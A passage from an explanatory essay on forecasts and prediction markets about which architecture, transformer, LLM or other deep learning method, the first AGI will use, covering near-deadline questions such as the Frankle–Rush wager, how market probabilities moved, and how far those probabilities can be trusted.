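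A respondent who counted reasoning models as a current approach was making a much bolder prediction, and the 2026 results are some evidence against it. ARC Prize thought its next test, ARC-AGI-3, would require new ideas. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on it in July 2026, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. Outsiders can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI needed a new idea for that or more of what it already had.

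In the same survey, about 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning. This result is harder to reconcile with a 95% forecast. The symbolic share has no clear unit, so one respondent might consider a language model that checks its proofs with a program like Lean half symbolic, while another might consider it barely symbolic. But anyone who expects AGI to be half symbolic should give deep learning 95% only if "based on" is interpreted very loosely.

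## What have questions with near deadlines shown?

Nobody can score a forecast about the first AGI until it arrives, but several questions are about which architecture will lead the field on a fixed date. A judge picks the best model on that date and decides whether it is a transformer. The judge of a first-AGI question would have to make the same decision about the first AGI. Two of these deadlines have passed, and a wager between two researchers ends on 1 January 2027.

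### Two questions about the end of 2025

Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) is about language modeling in December 2025. Matthew Barnett wrote it, as well as the questions on deep learning and robotic AGI. It opened on 27 July 2020, three years after the transformer was introduced and two months after GPT-3. On 3 November 2025, four weeks before the deadline, the community prediction from 66 forecasters was 94%.

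In 2020, "state of the art for language modeling" had a fairly exact meaning, because researchers compared models by their perplexity on standard texts such as the Penn Treebank. The companies with the best models have since largely stopped publishing such scores. *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (Barnett, 2021) asked for the best Penn Treebank result by the end of 2024, and Metaculus annulled that question on 1 January 2025. Judging the state of the art in December 2025 would have required broader evidence, such as tests of reasoning and coding.

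The AI researcher Leo Gao's criteria for Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* make a "no" resolution much harder to reach. ("SOTA" means "state of the art".) The market resolves "yes" if the leading language model is "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications", and "no" if that model differs from a transformer at least as much as a transformer differs from a recurrent network. If evaluations conflict, Gao decides which model is better. A result too close to call counts as a "yes", because no rival has clearly overtaken the transformer.

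These rules don't cover a network that is too unusual to recognize as a transformer but still closer to one than a recurrent network is. Gao wanted to detect "a major paradigm shift", so such a network should probably count as a yes. Traders asked whether specific designs would count as transformers, including Mamba, Monarch Mixer (a Stanford design without attention) and a type of diffusion model. One trader was told "Probably not" and asked to give more detail.

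The price was 97% on 14 December 2025. One trader who had bet on yes looked only at frontier models, and would have been surprised if a lab had paid for a huge training run on a new architecture. The trader did not claim that transformers were the best possible design.

The latest archived copies of both pages predate the deadlines, so the official resolutions and any disputes over them are unconfirmed. Based on the facts, both questions should resolve yes. Google's model card described Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models that December, as transformer-based, and no company had announced a leading language model of any other kind. OpenAI had not published its designs in detail, but Gao's rule for close calls would allow for much of the doubt about them.

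### The Frankle–Rush wager

Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar bet with Jonathan Frankle, who later became chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still be the best at most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet that it would not.

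Rush explained his reasons in an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. While preparing a talk for students on how transformers had changed in five years, he found that almost nothing important had changed. Progress had come from data and pre-training, and code from 2017 was still roughly up to date. He wondered whether the next five years would be the same. S4, a state-space model Albert Gu worked on before Mamba, also impressed him, and he liked the idea that someone in a lab with a small budget could find something radically new.

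Even so, Rush told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He said that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead, so they will avoid a major change of architecture even if a better one exists. He also described a loop in which hardware makers build chips around transformers because transformers work, which makes other designs harder to explore. He said the bet was about "the sociology of science" as well as its progress.

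Even if Frankle wins, the transformer may not be the best design for language. The wager is therefore more relevant to Barnett's market on robotic AGI than to Isaac King's market on what LLMs can do.

Frankle thinks good architectures are extremely hard to find, according to TubeGraph's automatic summary of his interview with the investment firm Redpoint. Before transformers, the leading networks for language were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and the field took about a generation to move from LSTMs to transformers. Frankle thinks science moves in big leaps followed by periods of consolidation, so it would be "ahistorical" to expect something to far outperform the transformer. He also acknowledges that LSTMs might have done well if companies had put the same effort into scaling them.

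LSTMs date from 1997 and the transformer from 2017. Another twenty-year gap would put the next major architecture around 2037, well after the wager ends, but one interval is a poor basis for a forecast, and far more people are now looking for new architectures.

A Manifold trader complained that the wager's web page gave no details, so the meaning of "Transformer-like" depends on what the two men agree. Three kinds of borderline case have come up:

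- **Mixtures of experts:** A trader who asked Rush about these models reported his view that the whole model is a transformer as long as each expert is one. Taken literally, this doesn't quite fit, because the experts in most language models are only alternative feed-forward networks inside a transformer. The intention is clear enough, and it matters, because Gemini 3 Pro and many other leading models are mixtures of experts.
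- **Diffusion models:** These start with noise and refine it over many steps, and the diffusion models that write text can work on many words at once. But the network that does the refining may itself consist of transformer blocks. Rush told Potts that he wasn't sure whether such a model would count and would have to talk to Frankle.
- **Hybrids:** One trader asked about Jamba, which consists mostly of Mamba layers. A trader betting on yes was willing to count transformers combined with supporting components, such as document retrieval. Jamba's Mamba layers are far more than a supporting component, and neither Rush nor Frankle appears in the thread to settle the matter.

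Manifold's market on the wager stood at 64% on 19 April 2026, with 129 traders. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024) uses the same date as the wager and much the same wording. It stood at 98% on 22 November 2025, with 19 forecasters, and Metaculus plans to resolve it on 2 January 2027.

### Carlini's question and Barnett's market for 2027

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) invites readers to answer about 30 questions. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning and computer security, had noticed that people with confident opinions about AI often stated them too vaguely to be refuted. Readers give a probability for half of the questions and, for the rest, a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Carlini offers to email them a reminder of their predictions every January from 2026 to 2030.

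Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* is about one of the questions, the chance that the best AI system on 1 January 2027, and again on 1 January 2030, will be recognizable as a slight modification of the LLMs of 2024. Carlini judges "recognizable" by the change between 2017 and 2024. Someone who knew the original transformer would have understood the core idea of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, despite many improvements to its design and training. The best model of 2027 or 2030 has to be recognizable as an improved Llama in the same way.

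Diffusion and state-space models count as new architectures under this rule. A diffusion model built from transformer blocks could therefore make the answer to this question no, while its status in the Frankle–Rush wager would be open to negotiation. Tool use doesn't affect the answer, because Carlini's definition of an AI system includes LLMs that use the internet or run code.

On 24 November 2025 the prices were 80% for 2027 and 52% for 2030. If a transformer that loses the lead never regains it, these prices imply a 65% chance (52/80) that a transformer leading in 2027 will still lead in 2030. That works out to about a 13% chance of losing the lead each year, which adds up to 35% over the three years. Only four people had traded, so these figures are little more than the opinion of a small group.

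Barnett's Manifold market *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* covers models that handle images or other media as well as text. Barnett alone picks the most capable public model, based on benchmarks, personal experience and the range of tasks it can do. The market's definition of a transformer lists almost the same required parts and permitted changes as the one in the robotic AGI market. It explicitly allows external tools, search and retrieval on top of the network, so a search program added to a transformer wouldn't be treated as the model's core.

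This market stays open until information about the architecture is available, whereas the robotic AGI market defaults to no when evidence is missing. A secretive company could therefore keep this market open long after 2027. It stood at 63% on 29 October 2025, with ten traders.

Another question, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, resolves yes if transformers no longer dominate most of four fields: language, computer vision, multimodal learning and time-series forecasting. A new design that took over only language would not be enough. The price on 19 April 2026 was 15%, with six traders.

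### Which architecture leads in late 2026?

The leading models are still publicly described as transformers. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a June article on a Chinese business-news site, describes GPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other mainstream model this way. In *The Paper That Created Modern AI*, Carnes (2026) wrote in August that anyone who uses a modern AI model is relying on the 2017 architecture. Neither article reports inspecting a particular model, and the companies behind the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2, keep most details private.

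OpenAI's hiring is a more useful clue. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and a joint leader of Google's Gemini project, left Google to become OpenAI's head of architecture research. 龙 reported in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* that Shazeer would both explore new architectures and develop the transformer further. OpenAI was evidently still building on transformers that summer, while also looking for what might replace them.

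TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) attributes the transformer's position to how well it scales. The transformer improves unusually smoothly with more data, parameters and computing power, even if other designs are more elegant or efficient. A company about to spend a large sum on one training run has good reason to value that smooth improvement.

Kimi K3, whose design is public, is a hybrid that still uses ordinary attention in about a quarter of its layers. The leading closed models very probably use self-attention too, but outsiders don't know whether they use it in every layer.

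In *The End of Transformers?*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) had already considered the narrower question of whether "pure-attention" transformers would keep their dominance. They reviewed recurrent networks, state-space models, hybrids and forms of attention that need less compute. Even if hybrids replace pure-attention transformers, most of the forecasting questions could still resolve in the transformer's favor.

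It is also hard to tell when a hybrid has taken the lead. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, compared its transformer Olmo 3 with a hybrid version and concluded that a single overall figure for prediction error is not detailed enough to rank them. The hybrid had a particular advantage on open-class words, such as nouns and verbs. The wager refers to "most benchmarked tasks", so if two models were close, the winner could depend on the choice of benchmarks.

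Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a model that is significantly better than earlier LLMs and meaningfully different from a transformer that generates one token at a time. A hybrid qualifies if it is a "significant fusion of a transformer with other components". A diffusion LLM also qualifies, but a mixture of experts does not. If the best model at the end of 2026 were a much-improved hybrid, this market could resolve YES and Frankle could still win the wager.

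| Question | Last archived forecast | Due | If the leader were a hybrid like Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's question for December 2025 | 94% (3 November 2025) | 1 December 2025 | Probably yes, as "transformer derived" |
| Gao's market | 97% (14 December 2025) | Start of 2026 | Yes, as a transformer with modifications |
| Frankle–Rush wager | Metaculus 98% (22 November 2025); Manifold 64% (19 April 2026) | 1 January 2027 | Probably yes, if both men call it "Transformer-like" |
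| Carlini's question | 80% for 2027 and 52% for 2030 (24 November 2025) | 1 January of each year | Unclear, because state-space models are new but the rule doesn't mention hybrids |
| Barnett's multimodal market | 63% (29 October 2025) | End of 2027, or when the design is known | Yes, if the recurrent layers can replace positional encoding |
| Market on a significant advancement | 27% (19 April 2026) | 31 December 2026 | Yes, meaning a new architecture, if the model is also much better |

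Frankle is therefore very likely to win. Less than a month remains before the deadline, and Rush would need a leading model that neither man considers transformer-like. Public evidence suggests that the leading models are transformer-like. Carlini's question for 2027 will probably also resolve yes, though this is less certain because its wording is stricter.

### From a few years' lead to the first AGI

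Transformers, loosely defined, have kept their lead since forecasting on these questions began. How much this matters for the first AGI depends on when it arrives.

Suppose that in July 2020 someone thought transformers had either a 5% or a 20% chance of losing the lead each year, and considered the two rates equally likely. Transformers would have about a 76% chance of still leading in December 2025 at the lower rate, and about a 30% chance at the higher one. Because transformers were still leading, this person should now give the lower rate a probability of 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.30), or about 72%.

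The chance that transformers keep the lead is then about 65% for five more years and about 20% for 25 more years. Before the 2025 result, the same person would have given 55% to a five-year run, so the result raises that figure only modestly. This person should expect an AGI built in 2030 to be a transformer and one built in 2050 to be something else. The exact figures depend on the two rates, but with any constant yearly risk, the probability that the first AGI is a transformer falls the later it is built.

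The risk might not stay constant, since Rush's loop between chips and models would lower it over time. One trader in the Manifold version of the wager sold a bet on no because they expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO instead. If these methods keep producing large gains, companies have less need to replace the architecture.

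Other reasons suggest that the risk is rising. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach estimates that a transformer with 70 billion weights needs about 320 gigabytes of memory just to store the keys and values for a million-token text. Dubach also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that another architecture remains to be found that will improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Gao's market required a change of about that size to resolve no. Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, told Effron in *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are* that he doubted whether transformers could generalize as people do, although he used AI every day and found it made his research ten times as productive.

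The results so far are better evidence for some first-AGI questions than for others. They are most relevant to Barnett's question, because its generous definition of a transformer is close to the ones that Gao and the two bettors used. Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer requires attention to do more than half of the mixing, which none of the near-deadline questions has tested. If hybrids with a little attention gradually replaced pure transformers as the leading models, the near-deadline questions could all resolve yes and Manifold's market could still resolve no.

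The questions barely tested forecasts about deep learning. Mamba, Monarch Mixer and diffusion models are also deep learning methods, so if one of them had taken the lead in 2025, Gao's market might have resolved no without giving anyone a reason to lower their forecast on Barnett's original question.

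## How have the probabilities moved, and why?

Forecasters' confidence in deep learning has hardly changed since late 2024, but their confidence in large language models (LLMs) has swung widely. The probability in Isaac King's market on whether LLMs can reach AGI dropped as low as 37% around November 2024 and stood at 75% the following April. The oldest question, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), stood at 1.3% in October 2025.

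The table lists the dated forecasts for each question, oldest first.

| Question | Site | Forecasts | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI is based on deep learning | Metaculus | 95% (October 2024), 95% (November 2024), 95% (November 2025) | 267, rising to 274 |
| Brain emulation comes first | Metaculus | 1.3% (October 2025), 1% (November 2025) | 434 in October 2025 |
| LLMs are capable of AGI | Manifold | 61% (20 September 2024), 48% (15 December 2024), 60% (27 February 2025), 75% (3 April 2025), 74% (7 June 2025) | 72, rising to 98 |
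| First AGI is a transformer | Manifold | 51% (1 February 2026), 44% (23 February 2026) | Not shown |
| First robotic AGI is transformer-like | Manifold | 29% (19 June 2025), 31% (30 October 2025), 31% (7 February 2026) | 8 throughout |
| Tweaking current LLMs leads to AGI | Manifold | 18% (5 April 2025), 19% (9 May 2026) | 26, then 27 |
| Transformers lead in December 2025 | Metaculus | 85% (October 2024), 87% (January 2025), 90% (August 2025), 94% (November 2025) | 62 in January 2025, rising to 66 |
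| Transformers lead on 1 January 2027 | Metaculus | 72% (October 2024), 90% (probably February 2025), 92% (August 2025), 98% (November 2025) | 13, rising to 20 |
| Frankle wins the wager with Rush | Manifold | 56% (2024 or 2025), 64% (19 April 2026) | 126, rising to 129 |

### Deep learning at 95%

Matthew Barnett's question about deep learning opened in June 2020, but the earliest dated forecast is from October 2024, so it is unclear whether forecasters were this confident from the start. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that he should have cited the question in a recent debate, which suggests the forecast already favored deep learning.

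Alexander also described a rule that does not appear in archived copies of the question page. Under this rule, the answer is yes if experts believe that "all" or "most" of the first AGI is based on deep learning, so a few neural layers for processing images wouldn't be enough. Alexander asked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, for a probability, but Marcus gave no clear estimate because he doubted that anyone could quantify "most".

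The 95% is a median, and the mean in Barnett's question was about ten points lower. A crowd in which four-fifths said 95% and the rest said 45% would produce those two figures. The median also doesn't move when a forecaster who is already above it becomes more confident, even if they go from 96% to 99.5% and so cut their estimated chance of a no to an eighth of what it was. Forecasters could therefore have seen a lot of good news about deep learning since 2024 without the median visibly changing.

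### A plateau in pre-training, then reasoning models

King's market on Manifold has the most eventful record. Its price was 61% on 20 September 2024, eight days after OpenAI released o1-preview. In November a trader quoted the Reuters report about a plateau in pre-training. Someone also posted a remark by Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, that just making transformers bigger was "not going to lead to human level general intelligence". Around this time a trader bought NO shares at 37%.

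Purchases interrupted the fall. Manifold shows that one purchase of 500 mana, half of what a new user starts with, raised the price from 40% to 65%. It appears beside the reply that pre-training had plateaued but LLMs had not. Another purchase, of 250 mana, raised the price from 54% to 63%. By 15 December the price was back down to 48%. The timing of the fall and the comments both fit the news about pre-training, which makes this the best-supported link between an event and a price in the table. The news may not explain how far the price fell on any given day, because one person could move it by 25 points.

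Five days after the price was 48%, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another reasoning model, on 24 February. The price was 60% on 27 February and 75% by 3 April.

Only the Claude models come up in the traders' comments. One trader betting on yes pointed out on Manifold that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its updated version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out about four months apart, each with a major improvement in coding. The trader saw writing code as a search for programs that solve a problem, and so as a sign of general ability. On this view, a model that keeps improving at this search also gets better at solving problems it has never seen.

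This attributes part of the recovery to the reasoning models, though the evidence is weaker than it is for the fall. Nobody in the comments mentions o3 or R1. The trader who praised Claude also described betting "to signal" knowledge of how the market would resolve, so part of the rise may reflect one very confident person's bets.

By June 2025, when the probability was 74%, a skeptical trader on Manifold had argued that something close to a plain transformer probably couldn't learn efficiently enough from limited data in unfamiliar situations. But the trader thought "one deep insight" might produce an architecture that was "transformerish but also meaningfully different".

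### Moves without an explanation

The Manifold market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer fell from 51% to 44% in three weeks of February 2026, and the comments don't explain why. The only one is from a trader asking anyone who wants to buy NO to get in touch. Demis Hassabis had talked at Davos in January about missing breakthroughs, but that was before the 51% price.

Two of the flattest series come from markets with almost no trading, so their prices mostly reflect old opinions. Between April 2025 and May 2026, the best scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from single digits to above 80%, largely because of reasoning models. These models probably count as tweaks under the rules of the Manifold market on tweaking current LLMs, yet that market's price rose by only one point. It gained one trader in that time, and total betting rose from 931 to 997 mana. The market on robotic AGI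 rose from 29% to 31% between June 2025 and October 2025, with 10 mana of new trading.

### How an approaching deadline raises a forecast

Metaculus' forecast that transformers would still lead in December 2025 rose steadily from 85% in October 2024 to 94% in November 2025. It should have risen even if nobody had learned anything about AI, because there was less time left for transformers to lose the lead.

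In mid-October 2024 there were about 13.5 months to go, so a forecast of 85% implied a risk of roughly 1.2% a month. If the monthly risk stays the same, the chance of lasting the remaining *m* months is

0.85^(*m* / 13.5)

This gives 88% in mid-January 2025, 96% in mid-August and 99% at the start of November, compared with forecasts of 87%, 90% and 94% in those months. The passing of time can account for the entire rise, and forecasters ended up less confident than it would justify. Some may not have updated their old forecasts, and others may have worried about how Metaculus would judge a hybrid.

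For the question about 1 January 2027, by contrast, the passage of time explains only about half of the 26-point rise. The forecast was 72% in October 2024, with about 26.5 months left, and 98% in late November 2025, when the same method gives 85%. Most of the other half of the rise came early. The forecast had already reached 90% when only 16 people had answered, probably in February 2025, and time alone would have raised it to 76% by then.

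Reasoning models are a plausible cause, because they reduced the pressure to replace the transformer. But three people had also joined a group of thirteen, and the median of such a small group can jump when a few newcomers are confident.

Metaculus lists five "key factors" beside the forecast, but they are little help. They feature PaLM and Megatron, language models from 2022 and 2021. Metaculus says all five make a yes more likely, but the heavy computation that attention needs on long texts and the success of Eagle 7B, which isn't a transformer, are reasons to expect a no.

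The market probability for the wager between Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush rose from 56% to 64%. The only recorded reason came from the trader who expected research to shift to reinforcement learning.

### The argument for continuity

In May 2026, Alexander made the case for continuity in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was responding to people who think LLMs can't become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away. He was willing to grant that LLMs can't become AGI, but asked how much of today's technology a new paradigm would have to replace.

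He lists the main steps towards current LLMs as neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chains of thought in 2024. The steps form something like an evolutionary tree, so even if the first AGI isn't an LLM, the two will share an ancestor on the list. The disagreement is about how far back that ancestor is.

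Alexander thinks AGI will very likely be a neural network, because the human brain is one and has general intelligence. He also expects it to use deep learning, with a little less confidence, because that seems a reasonable way to get a computer to learn as the brain does. Many of the forecasters behind the 95% probably reason similarly. The brain shows that a neural network can be generally intelligent, but it is weaker evidence that the first AGI will be a network trained by backpropagation, which is probably not how brains learn.

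For the later steps, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, if a method has led for *t* years, then

chance of a successor within *s* years = *s* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 9 ÷ 18, or 50%, chance of an equally revolutionary advance within nine years, and a 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to sixteen years before 2026, it gives 50% within sixteen years and 25% within a little over five. These results match the figures in the essay.

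He thinks even these waits are too long, because the field keeps gaining researchers and AI systems will soon contribute too. He also doesn't expect a long delay between an invention and its full use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. A lab that believed in a new design in 2030 could train a very large model with it almost immediately.

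All this is an argument that AGI may come soon whatever the method, so it has mixed implications for which method the first AGI will use. If a successor to transformers arrived quickly, an early AGI would be less likely to be a transformer. But Alexander also argues that labs won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try ideas they already have, and then growth at the old rate from where LLMs stopped. The first AGI would therefore be an LLM if it arrived before the stall, but might be something else if it arrived later.

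Lindy's Law is most useful when you know only something's age, and forecasters know much more than that about transformers. The result also depends on which advances you count as big enough. The gaps between Alexander's last five steps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They probably shrink because recent advances look bigger now than they will in twenty years, so they are weak evidence that another breakthrough is due any day.

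### The argument for new methods

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to work on alternatives to the LLM. The publication Transformer interviewed some of them and described the work of others in its 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Their most persuasive complaint is that machines need much more experience than people do to learn a skill. The article's writer learned to drive with 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still sometimes drives in circles for no apparent reason.

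Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs a world model, which lets it predict the results of an action before taking it. In his design, one part of the system learns by watching and listening, while another acts and learns from the consequences. A robot that Meta built on V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, learned to follow commands to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

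David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, objects to the data LLMs are trained on. LLMs get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, and reinforcement learning refines how they use it. Silver wants reinforcement learning to produce the knowledge as well. His example is AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying any human games and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and success is much harder to define for most of what people do. Silver raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for a company called Ineffable Intelligence.

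Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, is further from the mainstream. He compares an LLM to a very dense net that will always have small holes, however much data the model is trained on. A trained model can recombine what it has stored, but he thinks it can't come up with truly new concepts. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines a language model with symbolic procedures that build and revise a graph of concepts. In an early demonstration, the system proposed a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When the article's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them.

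LeCun and Silver are both relying on deep learning. If either reached AGI first, Barnett's question would almost certainly resolve yes, and the first AGI would not be an LLM. It could still be a transformer, depending on the type of network used. Cao's approach could lead to a no on deep learning if experts decided that the symbolic part was mainly responsible for the result. Investors have put $13.5 million into Unreasonable Labs and more than $2 billion into the other two companies. Three startups are a tiny sample, but the difference fits the forecasts. Many skeptics of LLMs want a different kind of deep learning, so their arguments lower the probability that the first AGI will be an LLM but barely change the probability that it will use deep learning.

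The alternatives are also at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, called today's general-purpose versions "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 language model. These models need huge amounts of first-person video of everyday tasks, and some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. LLMs may develop world models of their own. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it formed an internal picture of the board without ever being shown one. In a later study, transformers learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but their internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

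Hassabis takes a middle position. He told a podcast that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas were still missing at about 50%. Transformer itself says LLMs are increasingly likely to pass some threshold for general intelligence before another approach overtakes them.

Adam Marblestone of the research organization Convergent Research raised the possibility that a scaled-up LLM might fall short of AGI but still be a good enough researcher to invent its successor. He doesn't expect this soon, while others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. Many people might already count such an LLM as AGI. But if it couldn't assemble a model car, it would fail Metaculus's stricter test, and the first AGI under that test would be whatever the LLM had invented.

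### How earlier AGI dates change the forecast

Forecasts about the method also depend on when people expect AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Metaculus's median was 50 years away in 2020 and less than ten by 2025. For the stricter test, the median moved from July 2033 to May 2033 between June and December 2025. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* quotes the May 2033 figure. The median then moved much faster, reaching November 2030 in October 2026 and April 2030 by early December.

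Forecasters have underestimated such shifts before. In July 2020, Metaculus opened a question, *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), on the AGI date its best forecasters would give two years later. The crowd's final guess was May 2035, with an interquartile range of May 2031 to October 2040. The answer was June 2030.

The sooner AGI arrives, the less time a rival has to replace the transformer. Suppose someone gives the transformer an 85% chance if AGI comes early, 50% in a middle period and 20% if it comes late. News that makes them expect AGI sooner would raise their overall probability for the transformer, even if those three estimates stay the same.

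| When AGI arrives | Chance that it is a transformer | Probability of this period before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Late | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of a transformer** | | **61.5%** | **71.5%** |

Before the news, the overall chance is 0.5 × 85 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 20, or 61.5%. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 20, or 71.5%. The forecast has risen by ten points, although the person's opinion of transformers in each period has not changed.

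The three chances in the table are invented, but Alexander's rule produces a similar effect. Under his rule, the chance that transformers have no successor yet is 69% if AGI arrives in 2030, 39% if it arrives in 2040 and 21% if it arrives in 2060. With the same two sets of weights, the overall chance rises from 51% to 58%.

Actual forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ enough to change the transformer's overall chance. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, put about 28% on AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2043. Corresponding weights of 28% for early arrival, 22% for middle and 50% for late give the transformer a chance of about 45%. On Metaculus in October 2026, the median for the stricter test was late 2030, and forecasters put 25% on dates after October 2036. Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% raise the transformer's chance to 60%. Samotsvety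 and Metaculus used different definitions of AGI, so the 15-point gap is only a rough guide to how much timing matters.

Deep learning's probability rises much less when AGI is expected sooner, because few people expect anything to replace it even in the long run. If its chances are 98%, 95% and 85% for the three periods, the same news raises its overall probability from 94.5% to 96.1%. King's market shouldn't gain at all from this effect, since it is about what LLMs could do, not what comes first.

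The definition of AGI matters for the same reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that Metaculus's tests set a lower bar than many definitions do. A system will probably pass an easier test sooner, when transformers are more likely to be in the lead. An easier test therefore favors transformers, even if their designers have no advantage on the test itself.

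In practice, news that makes people expect AGI sooner usually also changes their opinions about the method. If LLMs have improved faster than expected, the transformer's 85% chance if AGI arrives early should go up as well. It should go down if a company has made rapid progress with some other design. With the later set of weights, lowering that figure alone to 65% would give the transformer an overall chance of 57.5%, lower than before the news.

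## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 98% chance that transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In April 2026, Manifold's market on the Frankle–Rush wager, which has nearly the same wording, stood at 64%.

No rival overtook the transformer between those dates. Anyone who believed the Metaculus figure could have bought YES shares on Manifold for 0.64 mana and expected 0.98 back, a return of 53% in eight and a half months. Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush still have to agree on what "Transformer-like" means, which justified some caution. But that risk would explain the whole gap between 98% and 64% only if traders expected them to rule against a leading transformer about one time in three. More likely, few people were trying to correct the price, since the market had gained only three traders since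 an earlier copy and pays out in play money.

A yes in the wager would be only weak evidence that Metaculus is the better site, because it is about 1.5 times as likely under Metaculus's figure as under Manifold's (0.98 ÷ 0.64). A no is 18 times as likely under Manifold's figure (0.36 ÷ 0.02), so it would be much stronger evidence for Manifold.

The gap between the forecasts for deep learning and transformers is even larger. Barnett's Metaculus question on deep learning had a median of 95%, while Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer stood at 44% in February 2026. If the definitions matched, the first AGI would have a 51% chance of using deep learning without being a transformer, slightly higher than its chance of being one. The remaining 5% would cover systems that don't use deep learning.

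The two questions define AGI differently, though. Barnett's question probably depends on Metaculus's four tests, and the transformer market on a long Turing test. Barnett's runs to the end of the century, while the transformer market is void if there is no AGI by 2049. The 95% is a median, and using the mean of 85% instead would cut the remainder from 51 points to 41.

Hybrids may account for much of the rest. In Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI*, which appears to use the same Turing test, "Transformer based or mix of Transformer and other architectures" stood at 75% in late 2024. If the 75% and the 44% are both right, they would leave 31 points for hybrids in which attention does less than half of the mixing, and only 20 points for deep learning with no transformer. This split is rough because the two prices are more than a year apart.

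### Prices that few people have checked

The market with the 75% option had 20 options and 28 traders. Six stood at exactly 50%, where each option starts, so probably nobody had bet on them. One of the six was whether the AGI's weights will change while people use it. A reader could easily mistake that 50% for a judgment that yes and no are equally likely.

Some of the options that people had traded had contradictory probabilities. The chances that the AGI would come from a company in the US, China or the EU were 89%, 34% and 32%, which add up to 155%. A trader could have bought a NO share in each for 0.11 + 0.66 + 0.68, or 1.45 mana. Unless companies from different regions collaborated or released AGIs simultaneously, at least two of the three shares would pay 1 mana each, for a profit of 38%. But the payment might not come until 2050, which would reduce the return to about 1.3% a year,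 and if there were no AGI by then, the trader would only get a refund.

Manifold reports that its calibration (how closely its probabilities match how often events happen) stops improving once a market has between 10 and 20 traders. By that standard, the markets on robotic AGI (8 traders) and on whether transformers are the last technology needed (9) are too small, while Isaac King's market on LLMs (98) is large enough. But the wager's market had 129 traders, nearly seven times as many people as the Metaculus question, and its price still looks much too low.

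The number of traders includes people who bet once and never came back. A student posting on Manifold (2025) compared prices in about 100 of its markets with those in matching markets on Polymarket, a real-money site. Some Manifold prices stayed the same while Polymarket's moved, and the student found that these markets had received little attention and "stayed mispriced for a while".

Play money may not be the main problem. Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* (2026) found that the company's play-money market was about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi, the largest real-money sites. Hypermind has an obvious interest in that result, but the finding suggests people will forecast carefully without cash at stake if the market is well designed and they keep paying attention to it.

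### Creators who bet on their own markets

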